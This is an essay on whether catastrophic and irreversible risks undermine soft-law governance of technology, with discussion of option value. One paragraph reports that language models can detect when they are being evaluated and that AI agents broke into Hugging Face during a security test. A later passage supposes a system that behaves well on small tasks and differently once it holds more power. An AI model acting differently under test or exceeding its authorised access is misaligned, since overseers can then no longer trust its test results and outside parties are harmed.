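# Whether Catastrophic and Irreversible Risks Undermine the Case for Soft Law

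## Soft law, and the argument that catastrophe defeats it

Soft law means guidelines, codes of conduct, technical standards, certification schemes and public pledges. These norms set substantive expectations about how people and companies should behave, but no court or regulator can directly enforce them. Hard law consists of the statutes, regulations, licences and treaties that create legal obligations. Many lawyers and policy analysts recommend soft law for new technologies, arguing that it is quick to write and to change when it turns out to be wrong. Critics answer that this advice suits technologies whose failures a society can survive and repair. They argue that it fails where one accident could kill a great many people or do permanent damage, or where the danger lies with a handful of companies that nobody else can check.

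Soft and hard law often cover the same dangerous activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes reactor safety standards that its member states are generally free to adopt or ignore, while in the United States no company may run a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In biosafety, scientists meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in 1975 agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Gary Marchant credits that meeting with pioneering the soft law governance of technology. American laboratories that keep anthrax bacteria, however, must register with the federal government. In artificial intelligence, researchers meeting at Asilomar in 2017 agreed on 23 non-binding principles, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers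 of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks, under threat of fines.

### Degrees of softness

The word "directly" matters in the definition, because Marchant lists several ways outsiders can enforce soft law indirectly. Insurers can make a risk management programme a condition of cover, and funders can attach a code of conduct to a grant. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's breach of its own public commitment as a deceptive business practice. A court hearing a negligence claim can take a well-known private standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. Most soft law for AI has had little such backing. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant described a database of 634 AI soft law programmes that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had compiled; about two-thirds had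 no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), from the study of international institutions, offers a more exact way to measure softness. It separates three dimensions along which a rule can be more or less like law. Obligation is how far the rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to implement and interpret the rule, to settle disputes about it and sometimes to make further rules. Each dimension is a continuum and can vary independently of the others. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with each continuum simplified to "high" and "low".

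| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition articles of the original European Economic Community treaty | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the environmental programme of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
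| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water does not fit neatly into a division between hard and soft law. It is hard law because it creates a legal obligation, and its terms are quite precise, but it delegates almost no legal authority and has no tribunal or inspectorate to enforce it.

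Abbott and colleagues also deliberately excluded from their definition how strict a rule is and whether anyone complies with it. An expressly non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty. This matters because people arguing from catastrophe can easily confuse whether precautions must come before the harm, whether they must be legally binding, and whether anybody enforces them. The 1975 Asilomar guidelines called for precautions in advance but bound no one. The law of damages binds everyone but mostly operates after somebody has been hurt. The test ban treaty imposes a binding duty in advance but has no enforcer. So showing that a danger calls for precautions in advance does not show that they must be legally binding.

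### The case for soft law as an argument

Advocates of soft law rarely set out their case step by step, but their writings support a reconstruction with four premises:

1. While a technology is new, people know little about its risks, its benefits or the direction it will take.
2. Binding rules that a government fixes at that stage are likely to be wrong, and likely to stay in force after people have learned better.
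3. People can try out soft rules, revise them and abandon them with much less trouble.
4. People can correct the mistakes they make along the way at a tolerable cost.

If all four hold, it makes sense to begin with soft law and to legislate later, if at all.

Advocates of soft law agree that little is known about a technology early on. Marchant calls the risks, benefits and trajectories of AI "all highly uncertain". The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, which summarizes two chapters of a 2020 book by the libertarian policy analyst Adam Thierer, attributes to him the stronger claim that most of the ethical dilemmas a technology raises cannot come to light until consumers, businesses and governments use it. On that view, more study before release would not help much.

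Advocates also point to the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law can. *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (Hagemann, Skees and Thierer, 2018) argued that this problem was already pushing American regulators of driverless cars, drones, connected devices and medical technology towards informal methods, and that soft law would become the norm for many industries. Early rules also tend to persist. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a Deloitte survey which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. The figure is only suggestive, since an agency may leave a rule alone because it still works.

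Soft rules do seem easier to change. They don't have to go through formal rulemaking, and several groups can try different approaches at the same time. The US Department of Transportation numbered its guidance on automated driving like software, with a version 2.0 in 2017 and a 3.0 in 2018, and described what companies "should consider" rather than what they must do. Soft rules are less certain to be faster to develop. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* broadly favours soft law, but concedes that technical standards can take years to develop and are then no faster than legislation.

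The premise about tolerable harm gets the least attention, perhaps because it is obviously true for most products. Thierer comes closest to defending it when he points out that recalls, deceptive-practices claims and product liability suits still back up soft law. Suppose a driverless car has faulty software. Some people are hurt, investigators find the fault, the company repairs its fleet and pays damages, and the next version of the guidance mentions the problem. The harm to the victims is grave, but the institutions that deal with it survive and learn from it.

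Another defence of soft law does not depend on any of this. Marchant considers soft law a second-best solution but recommends it because it is "often the only game in town, at least initially". He predicted in 2019 that AI would get no comprehensive traditional regulation for some time, unless a disaster provoked a drastic and badly matched response. The European Union adopted its AI Act five years later without such a disaster, so the prediction is out of date, at least for Europe. But where legislatures are slow or divided, a weak norm may still be better than none. A critic who shows that soft law is not the wiser choice must still answer the argument that it is the option available.

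### Three versions of the objection

The appeal to catastrophe does not affect most of the case for soft law. A technology that might cause a disaster is no easier to understand than any other, and an early rule for it is no more likely to be right. Critics deny that people can correct their mistakes without intolerable harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses this thought when he writes that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". Critics have three different reasons for this view, and they often combine them in one sentence.

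One reason is the size of the harm. Catastrophic harm is so large that those who cause it could not pay for it and a society could not absorb it as an ordinary loss. Correction may still be possible afterwards, but at an intolerable cost.

Another is permanence. Harm is irreversible when nobody can undo it at any acceptable cost within a relevant time. Correction then fails whether the harm is large or small, because those who caused it can behave differently next time but cannot restore what was lost.

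The remaining reason concerns who controls the risk. A risk lies in a few hands when the choices of a small number of developers largely determine whether the harm occurs, however large or lasting that harm would be. A cheap remedy may exist, but those few companies must choose to adopt it, and soft law gives outsiders no direct power to make them. Marchant, writing for the Carnegie Council, sees a related difficulty for AI in general: guidelines work best when companies gain by following them, and some of the guidelines AI needs would cut into profits.

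A risk can have some of these properties without the others. The extinction of Costa Rica's golden toad, last seen in 1989, is irreversible and a real loss, but it is not a catastrophe in the sense defined above. The Great Depression was catastrophic but reversible. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, far more than the banks and speculators involved could have compensated for. The economy as a whole regained its old level of output before the decade ended, though many of the people ruined did not recover. A risk can also sit with a single company and be neither catastrophic nor irreversible. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had most of them running again within days or weeks. Climate change may well be both catastrophic and irreversible, and its causes are spread over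 billions of people.

A reply to one version of the argument may therefore leave the others unanswered. Someone who shows that a society could rebuild after a given disaster has answered the objection about irreversibility, but not the one about scale. Irreversibility is also too common to rule out soft law by itself. Every fatal accident is irreversible for the person who dies, and if that were enough, soft law would be ruled out even for the safety of ladders and swimming pools. A critic who relies on irreversibility must also appeal to the scale of the loss or to the future choices it closes off.

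### A concession from soft law's own side

Some advocates of soft law accept part of the objection. In 2020 Thierer wrote on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that describes its purpose as keeping politicians' hands off technology, that in some cases "soft law simply will not cut it". He meant existential threats that are significant in scope, severity and probability. He said these would still require hard law, even though it would face many of the difficulties that had pushed other fields towards soft law.

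In his usage, an existential risk must bear directly on humanity's ability to survive. The term covers chemical and nuclear weapons but not the effect of social media on privacy, however serious. He warned that if people give every worry this label, they lose the ability to rank risks and decide where scarce public resources should go. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, repeated the warning and added that constant talk of catastrophe would desensitise people to the narrower class of technologies that warrant such concern.

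The warning is sound, but it doesn't settle which risks belong in the exception. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but would not end humanity, so a strict reading of the 2020 post would exclude it. Thierer set a broader standard in his 2022 paper, where he argued that precautionary restraints are easiest to justify when harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. That claim concerns acting in advance, while the 2020 post concerned binding law, and a person could accept either without the other. In 2023 he allowed that lethal autonomous weapons might call for some precautionary regulation. He also doubted that global controls could be enforced, and argued that even where precaution is warranted, soft-law measures "may be the only options available".

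This concession does not make Thierer a supporter of binding rules for AI in general. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes his position on AI development as one in which government enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself through soft law. But if such a committed advocate of soft law grants that some dangers need hard law, the remaining disagreement is over which dangers those are, how probable a danger has to be before it counts, and whether hard law would work any better.

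### Not enough alone, or no place at all

The objection could support either of two conclusions, which require different evidence. The modest one is that soft law is not enough by itself where a mistake could be catastrophic, irreversible or in the control of a few. The sweeping one is that soft law has no place in such cases.

Few writers on either side would dispute the modest conclusion in principle. Some critics think soft law is insufficient, and Thierer says that "in many instances they are correct". Brookings assigns the core safety of vehicles to regulation and leaves the protocols they use to exchange information to soft law. The Carnegie Endowment (2000), summarizing a set of case studies in international law, reported that soft law supplemented binding law and seldom stood alone. That finding is old and comes from agreements between states, so it is weak evidence about companies,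 but it suggests that a choice between all soft and all hard law is unusual. The modest conclusion also leaves open the form of the hard law, since a binding rule can set a goal and let firms choose the method.

The sweeping conclusion also requires that the presence of soft law makes things worse, which it might do by falsely reassuring the public or taking pressure off legislators. Marchant acknowledges that organisations sometimes use soft law to appear to be dealing with a problem when they are not. But he also describes how soft law gradually "hardens" into regulation as experience with voluntary norms teaches legislators what to require. His example is a 2018 California concurrent resolution supporting the Asilomar AI principles. The resolution placed no duty on any developer, so it could as easily be cited as an example of a legislature endorsing soft law instead of making hard law.

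## What learning from mistakes requires

To govern by trial and error is to adopt a policy before knowing whether it is right and then revise it in light of its results. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how American regulators handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and global warming, describes this as a loop in which officials set a policy, observe its effects, correct what went wrong, and repeat. When advocates of soft law assume that people can correct their mistakes without intolerable harm, they are assuming that this loop will work.

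In the early history of pesticides, learning from mistakes worked with very little planning. Soon after farmers began to spray their orchards in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in a net, sprayed the tree as usual and found that a large share of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming. This advice was soft law, and orchardists quickly followed it.

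It worked because four conditions held. Somebody noticed the damage, somebody traced it to the spraying, the damage was small enough for both trades to survive, and the farmers changed their practice before they killed many more bees. A society that relies on trial and error needs all four, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

### Where the loop can break

People can't correct an error until they notice it, and some errors take decades to show. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. By the 1980s, more than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use in the United States, far more than anyone could monitor.

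People may also notice harm without being able to explain it. The pesticide EDB causes cancer in animals at high doses. Researchers cannot deliberately give it to people, and people exposed to small amounts may also have been exposed to many other possible causes of cancer. Morone and Woodhouse think regulators may never be able to test whether EDB also causes cancer in humans.

Correction can fail even when the error is known and has done no harm. Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which melted part of a reactor's core, a similar problem had appeared at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received information about the problem but apparently overlooked it among the thousands of reports of minor faults that arrived every year.

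Soft law's flexibility helps mainly with this last step. An industry body can revise a guideline in weeks, but a quick revision does not help anyone detect a slow poison sooner or make an explosion smaller. It also affects only firms that choose to follow it.

### Wildavsky's defence of taking risks

The best-known defender of trial and error is the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted it with "trial without error", the policy of keeping a technology out of use until its promoters have solved the problems it will create. Wildavsky argued that this policy reduces safety as well as costing money, because people discover most of what makes them safer by trying things, and nobody can list in advance the benefits that a forbidden trial would have produced. His opening example was jogging. Someone who considered only the risk during a run would ban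 it, because a runner is more likely to have a heart attack then than while sitting, but regular runners have fewer heart attacks over the years.

He applied the same reasoning to regulation. Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers, summarizes two of his points. If a government bans a chemical that is slightly toxic but has a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about. And if a government makes everyone follow the practice now thought safest, nobody can try out a safer one. The second point counts against binding rules that prescribe a method, but much less against rules that only set a goal.

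Wildavsky also distinguished two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and preventing them. Resilience means coping with dangers once they have appeared and, in his phrase, "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape". He thought resilience was usually better, because most predictions of danger are wrong and money spent on a danger that never arrives is wasted, while wealth, medical skill and scientific knowledge are useful against almost any danger. He favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

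Wildavsky also made an exception for disaster, agreeing that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had described conditions so precarious that the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People in that position, they wrote, would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky therefore accepted the principle behind the appeal to catastrophe, but he feared that the exception would become the rule, because a regulator can forbid almost any new substance if the tiniest chance of irreversible disaster outweighs everything else.

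Wildavsky (1979), in a letter included in *Trial Without Error*, denied that the Three Mile Island accident had refuted his thesis that "no risk is the highest risk of all". Writing on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident began, he said that accidents only show that risk is part of life. His reply is fairly convincing for that accident, because residents within fifty miles received on average less than one percent of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year. But he gives no reason to accept an accident that a society could not absorb.

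### Bostrom's objection and Collingridge's advice

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". He defined these as risks whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human institutions for handling risk, he argued, grew out of repeated disasters, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, after which the survivors could adapt. Because nobody could adapt after an existential disaster, he concluded that people must foresee such threats and make the moral and economic sacrifices needed to prevent them.

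This is hard to dispute as a statement about the final event, but it applies to few events. Bostrom separated existential risks from global disasters that humanity could endure, and he put a decade-long worldwide tyranny and a conventional world war among the latter. Survivors could learn from such disasters, though the harm would be terrible. His argument rules out learning after extinction or permanent collapse. For lesser catastrophes, the objection has to be that the harm is too great to accept as a way of learning.

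An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies rejects even the narrow version. It argues that humans lack the power to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, and that they are strong enough to recover from the errors that come with normal scientific progress. Past recoveries are poor evidence for this, because people can only look back on them if humanity has survived so far.

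In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, once refineries and car engines depended on leaded petrol, the United States needed more than twenty years to remove lead from ordinary road fuel.

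Collingridge advised people to make decisions that they could reverse or correct later, and to keep technologies controllable even after they were in wide use, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Long lead times, large scale, competition and entrenched interests all make this advice harder to follow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, refines the point by separating what people know about a risk from how well they can control it. It counts risks that arise from scientific research, before anyone has deployed a technology, among those that people have managed more easily.

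Collingridge's advice concerns the technology as well as the rule, though people often take it to favour soft law because soft rules are easy to reverse. Being able to rewrite a guideline in a week does little good if hospitals and banks already depend on the product it covers. In some cases, a strict rule at the start, such as a limit on how widely a company may deploy a product, may keep later correction possible.

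### Making mistakes affordable

Morone and Woodhouse began their research expecting to find that American regulators had bungled and that trial and error was useless against catastrophic risks. They concluded instead that regulators had often, without quite planning to, modified trial and error so that they could use it safely. They recommend a three-step procedure.

1. Protect against the worst outcome, and err on the side of caution. The precautions can range from an outright ban, through limits on use, to containment and plans for reducing the damage.
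2. Reduce the uncertainty. Test the most serious possibilities first, and watch experience closely for early warnings.
3. Revise the precautions. Tighten them if the danger turns out to be worse than people feared, and relax them if it turns out to be milder.

The designers of early nuclear reactors followed the first step. They assumed that builders and operators would make mistakes, and they added wide safety margins, backup systems and a containment building so that a mistake would not release radioactive material. Regulators of recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, came closest to following the whole procedure. They started with strict guidelines and relaxed them as evidence came in. Nuclear regulators mostly tightened their rules over time.

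People can create the conditions for learning when they are missing. If errors would be too severe, they can add protection first. If results come too slowly, they can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it could not wait to find out which method of enriching uranium would work. If causes are hard to untangle, they can run controlled pilot programmes. These steps avoid much of Wildavsky's complaint about anticipation because they don't require anyone to predict exactly which mistake will happen, but they do require precautions before the harm. That doesn't settle whether a statute should impose the precautions or whether scientists and companies could adopt them by agreement, provided that everyone who could cause the harm takes part.

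The book's evidence has limits, some of which it acknowledges. It covers only the United States, and it allows that luck and delayed effects explained some of the good record. Its account of the ozone layer also proved wrong about both the damage and the political response. It reported that the likely damage seemed somewhat smaller than scientists had first expected, and it considered international action improbable. But in 1985 British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the standard models had not predicted, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol.

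The procedure also works only if people can contain or test the danger. Morone and Woodhouse saw no way to contain a change in the global atmosphere and only limited ways to test one. For dangers like these, the cautious first step may have to be limiting the activity itself.

### What near misses and tests can teach

Three Mile Island was a near miss, a failure that could have been catastrophic but was not. Regulators learned from the accident and changed the rules on operator training, control panels and emergency procedures, and the industry set up an institute to collect and share incident reports. The accident also exposed gaps in experts' knowledge. They had done almost no research on melting cores in the 1960s and 1970s, because the policy was to prevent melting altogether, and they had wrongly assumed that nobody could stop a melt once it had begun.

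People can learn from even smaller failures through fault tree analysis. Reactor disasters are too rare for engineers to calculate their frequency from past cases, but engineers have plenty of experience with broken pumps and power cuts. To estimate the probability of a disaster, they list the sequences of failures that could lead to one, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add up the results.

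Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, its backup generators then fail one time in a hundred, and its crew fails to restore cooling one time in a hundred. The chance of disaster by this route is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 100,000 per year. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. If a once-in-a-thousand-years flood would disable the power supply, the generators and the repair equipment together, the true risk is at least a hundred times higher. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators.

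Experience rarely reveals such an error in time. In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal. For a reactor with two hundred close neighbours, it implied that an accident killing a hundred people should happen no more than once in a million years of operation. A hundred reactors that just met this standard would have such an accident about once in ten thousand years, and a hundred that were ten times more dangerous would have one about once in a thousand years. A few decades without such an accident are therefore little evidence of which kind of reactor a country has.

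Bostrom's claim is too strong for any danger that gives warnings. People cannot learn from their own extinction, but they may learn from the smaller failures that would precede it. How much they learn depends on whether the small failures resemble the large one, and sometimes they don't. Designers of the early, smaller reactors could rely on containment buildings. When companies began to build much larger reactors in the 1960s, nobody could guarantee that containment would hold, so the earlier record was no longer a good guide. Melting down a reactor on purpose would not help much either, because a meltdown can follow many courses and one experiment would show only one of them.

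Surviving a near miss can also make people careless. Hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. Because the crew returned safely each time, managers read the damage as evidence of a safety margin rather than as a warning, and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. In January 1986, a seal failed on *Challenger* and seven astronauts died.

Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. According to Morone and Woodhouse, many people in the nuclear industry feared that if they proposed a safety improvement for new reactors, opponents would cite it as proof that existing ones were unsafe and regulators would order expensive changes. Voluntary reporting is likely to be weakest for the most serious problems. Binding rules can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on whether they protect or punish the people who report problems.

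Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere when the system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. With AI, this can happen without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A test can also cause real damage, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

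### Kolt on the risks regulators overlook

*Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, applies Bostrom's kind of worry to AI regulation, although most of the disasters Kolt has in mind fall well short of extinction. A "black swan", a term Nassim Taleb made popular, is an event with extreme consequences that people find hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that regulators neglect such events because ordinary risk analysis encourages them to dismiss dangers that look improbable or that nobody can quantify, and that companies neglect them because they would bear only a small part of the losses. He gives the example of an attack on AI systems that control aviation, on the scale of September 11 or worse, which then sets off a war and does more harm than any later payment could make up for.

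He proposes that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated strategies in case one fails, choose methods that still work as AI spreads, keep experimenting with new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. His proposal for experiments resembles Morone and Woodhouse's approach. A regulator could pay people who find faults in high-risk AI systems, randomly assign them different levels of reward, and then plant some faults to see whether anyone finds them. This tests the regulation itself, and a failed test does little harm.

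Part of Kolt's complaint is now out of date. Under the draft of the European Union's AI Act that he examined, the provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions. Under the final Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents.

A more basic objection is that nobody can anticipate an event that is unpredictable by definition. Kolt can partly answer this, because many of his measures, such as independent monitoring of AI capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, would help regulators notice trouble early without relying on a forecast. His advice on worst outcomes is harder to defend. It draws on the maximin rule, under which a regulator chooses the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. But nearly every policy has a frightening worst case, including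 a restriction that delays a life-saving drug. Kolt acknowledges that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work on the rule he follows, considers it a poor guide to most public policy and reserves it for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. People in this debate disagree about whether AI is such a case.

### Resilience as a policy for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a conclusion much closer to Wildavsky's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to notice and correct errors. They also point out that experts disagree too deeply about catastrophic AI risk for anyone to calculate the right precaution. They therefore recommend policies that would help whichever side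 is right, an approach they call resilience. They take the idea partly from work by Marchant, the advocate of soft law.

Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of resilience includes preparing before harm occurs, so that people can limit the damage and recover. A request to a language model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defence in email filters and other protections outside the model. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, because such policies create single points of failure and leave everyone else unprepared if the restriction fails. But they also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and both may need hard law to be effective. A preference for resilience is therefore a weak argument for leaving everything to voluntary norms.

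Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress. He argued that people in many professions were already adopting AI far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's account allowed. If he is right, there may be too little time to learn from the first warning before serious harm occurs. Resilience also requires survivors with enough resources to rebuild, so it cannot be the only policy for a harm that might leave no survivors.

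Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the most extreme scenarios by arguing that companies would not hand important decisions to an AI system until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so dangerous faults would show up while they were still easy to fix. This is plausible for ordinary defects, but much less so if competition pushes companies to skip the early stages, or if a system behaves well in minor tasks and differently once it has more power. Mandatory incident reports would be one of the few ways outsiders could find out which of these is happening.

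## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

When a disaster would be too harmful to learn from, people may still be able to learn before they risk it, and economists have a way to value that chance. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a public authority that must decide whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much preserving it is worth. Their example, as Sunstein (2008) retells it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a virgin redwood forest that the authority could keep for recreation or open to loggers. If the authority keeps the forest this year, it can still sell the timber next year, but it cannot restore the old trees once they are cut. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached much the same result in 1974.

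An ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and a project passes if the total is positive. Applied to logging, this compares logging now with never logging and leaves out the possibility of deciding later. The value of that possibility is called option value. Fisher later specified that it exists when people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, expect to become less uncertain with time, and have at least one choice they cannot undo. They should then add something to the value of the reversible choice.

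### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 0.9 probability of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 0.1 probability of being disastrous and causing a loss of 800. The expected value of going ahead now is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10. This is positive, so going ahead is worthwhile by the ordinary expected-value standard.

Now suppose that a year of study would reveal whether the technology is safe but would reduce the gain by 15. Society would get 85 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is dangerous, since nobody would then release it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. That is 66.5 more than releasing the technology now, because society can drop it in the one case in ten where it would have been a disaster.

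If people could limit the loss to 50, perhaps by recalling the product, going ahead would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the loss stayed at 800 but people learned nothing from the year of study. At the end of that year, going ahead would be worth 0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 800 = −3.5, so the best choice would be to give up, which is worth 0.

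| Situation | Go ahead now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 800; study reveals the truth | 10 | 76.5 |
| Loss stopped at 50; study reveals the truth | 85 | 76.5 |
| Loss of 800; study teaches nothing | 10 | 0 |

The argument for waiting requires that the harm be irreversible and that people be able to gain the knowledge without deployment. Each condition can hold only partly. With these numbers, waiting is better unless people could keep the loss below 135, and it is better even if the study has only a 14 percent chance of revealing the truth.

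By the same figure, a permanent loss of 100 would not justify the delay. Sunstein describes permanence as an amplifier that worsens a serious harm but does not make a small one serious.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure option value. The first, from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning, given that one has held back, which in the example is 76.5 − 0 = 76.5. The second, from Dixit and Pindyck's work on business investment, is the net advantage of holding back when one expects to learn, which here is 76.5 − 10 = 66.5. The second is more useful to a regulator because it includes what society gives up by not going ahead.

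### If nobody knows the odds

The example depends on someone supplying a probability. Farber (2022) points out in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that analysts often cannot estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, because such events are extremely rare or have never happened. He includes runaway AI among these events.

A regulator does not need an exact probability of disaster to use this argument, only a reasonable belief that it is more than about 2 percent. If the other numbers stay the same, going ahead is best when the probability is below about 1.8 percent. Above about 11 percent, the expected value of going ahead is negative even without counting option value. Option value changes the answer only between those two figures. For advanced AI, however, informed people's estimates differ by more than the width of that range, and the range itself changes with the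 estimated size of the loss. The argument can help them identify what they disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### When only use can teach

Thierer's claim that most of a technology's problems cannot come to light until people use it directly challenges the second condition. If he is right, a pause before release is like the year of study that teaches nothing, because society gives up the technology's benefits and gets no information in return.

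A limited trial may avoid this problem. Suppose a company releases the technology to a tenth of its eventual users, learns from them whether it is safe, and serves everyone else a year late. If the technology is safe, society gains 10 at once and 76.5 later. If it is dangerous, and the damage is proportional to the number of users, society loses 80. The trial's expected value is 0.9 × 86.5 − 0.1 × 80 = 69.85, which is slightly less than that of waiting for a study that works, but far more than that of releasing the technology to everyone at once. Morone and Woodhouse similarly advise regulators to contain a danger while they learn about it.

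But if a small release can cause the whole loss of 800, the same trial is worth 0.9 × 86.5 − 0.1 × 800 = −2.15, and society would do better to abandon the technology.

Trials also allow partial commitments, whereas Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the argument for all-or-nothing choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions needed modifying once people could choose how far to develop. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, reports that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later. For example, a village that needs firewood to survive the winter gains little from keeping its options open for next year's forest.

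### Restraint also closes options

The most serious objection to this reasoning is that waiting has irreversible effects too. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. A person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a regulator delays a good drug for a year, approving it later does not help the patients who died waiting. An industry that moves abroad may never return, and a company that pauses may permanently lose its lead.

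Precautions can also commit money that nobody can recover. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that equipment with only one use is an irreversible investment, with fishing fleets as the usual example. A rule that makes power companies install such equipment also commits them to an irreversible investment. Sunstein therefore writes that regulators often deal with "irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

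This makes the advice to wait ambiguous. In the climate debate, people who favored "wait and learn" wanted governments to put off expensive cuts in emissions. Their opponents wanted to "act, then learn", because emitted gases would stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Judge Richard Posner called modest early cuts a way to buy an option on stopping the warming more cheaply later. Other analysts used the same theory to argue for smaller investments, since nobody could get the money back if warming turned out to be mild.

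When advocates of soft law say that legislators should wait because statutes are hard to repeal, they are making an option-value argument, like the people who wanted to delay emission cuts. Their argument also holds only if knowledge arrives in time and the harm from a bad statute is large compared with the harm from a bad release. A legislature can repeal a bad statute, though often late and after real losses. Winter and Bullock try to take both kinds of irreversibility seriously by proposing that governments keep their regulatory options open.

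The example already includes a loss of 15 from delay, and waiting remains the better choice until that loss reaches about 89 of the 100. An opponent of waiting therefore has to show that the loss is very large, not just that it is permanent. A single company could easily lose that much by giving up its lead. Society usually loses less, because a rival will supply much the same benefits, unless that rival is also more reckless.

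The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, complains in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that opponents of precaution talk as if every choice had equivalent risks on both sides. It argues that drilling offshore oil wells could cause a catastrophe, while saving energy instead carries no appreciable risk. This example is probably too favourable to its case, because conservation measures can be costly. But the complaint is fair as a warning against stopping at the observation that everything is risky. Sunstein goes further, writing that everything depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, and he concludes that the permanent losses from climate change justify the permanent costs of reducing emissions.

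### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

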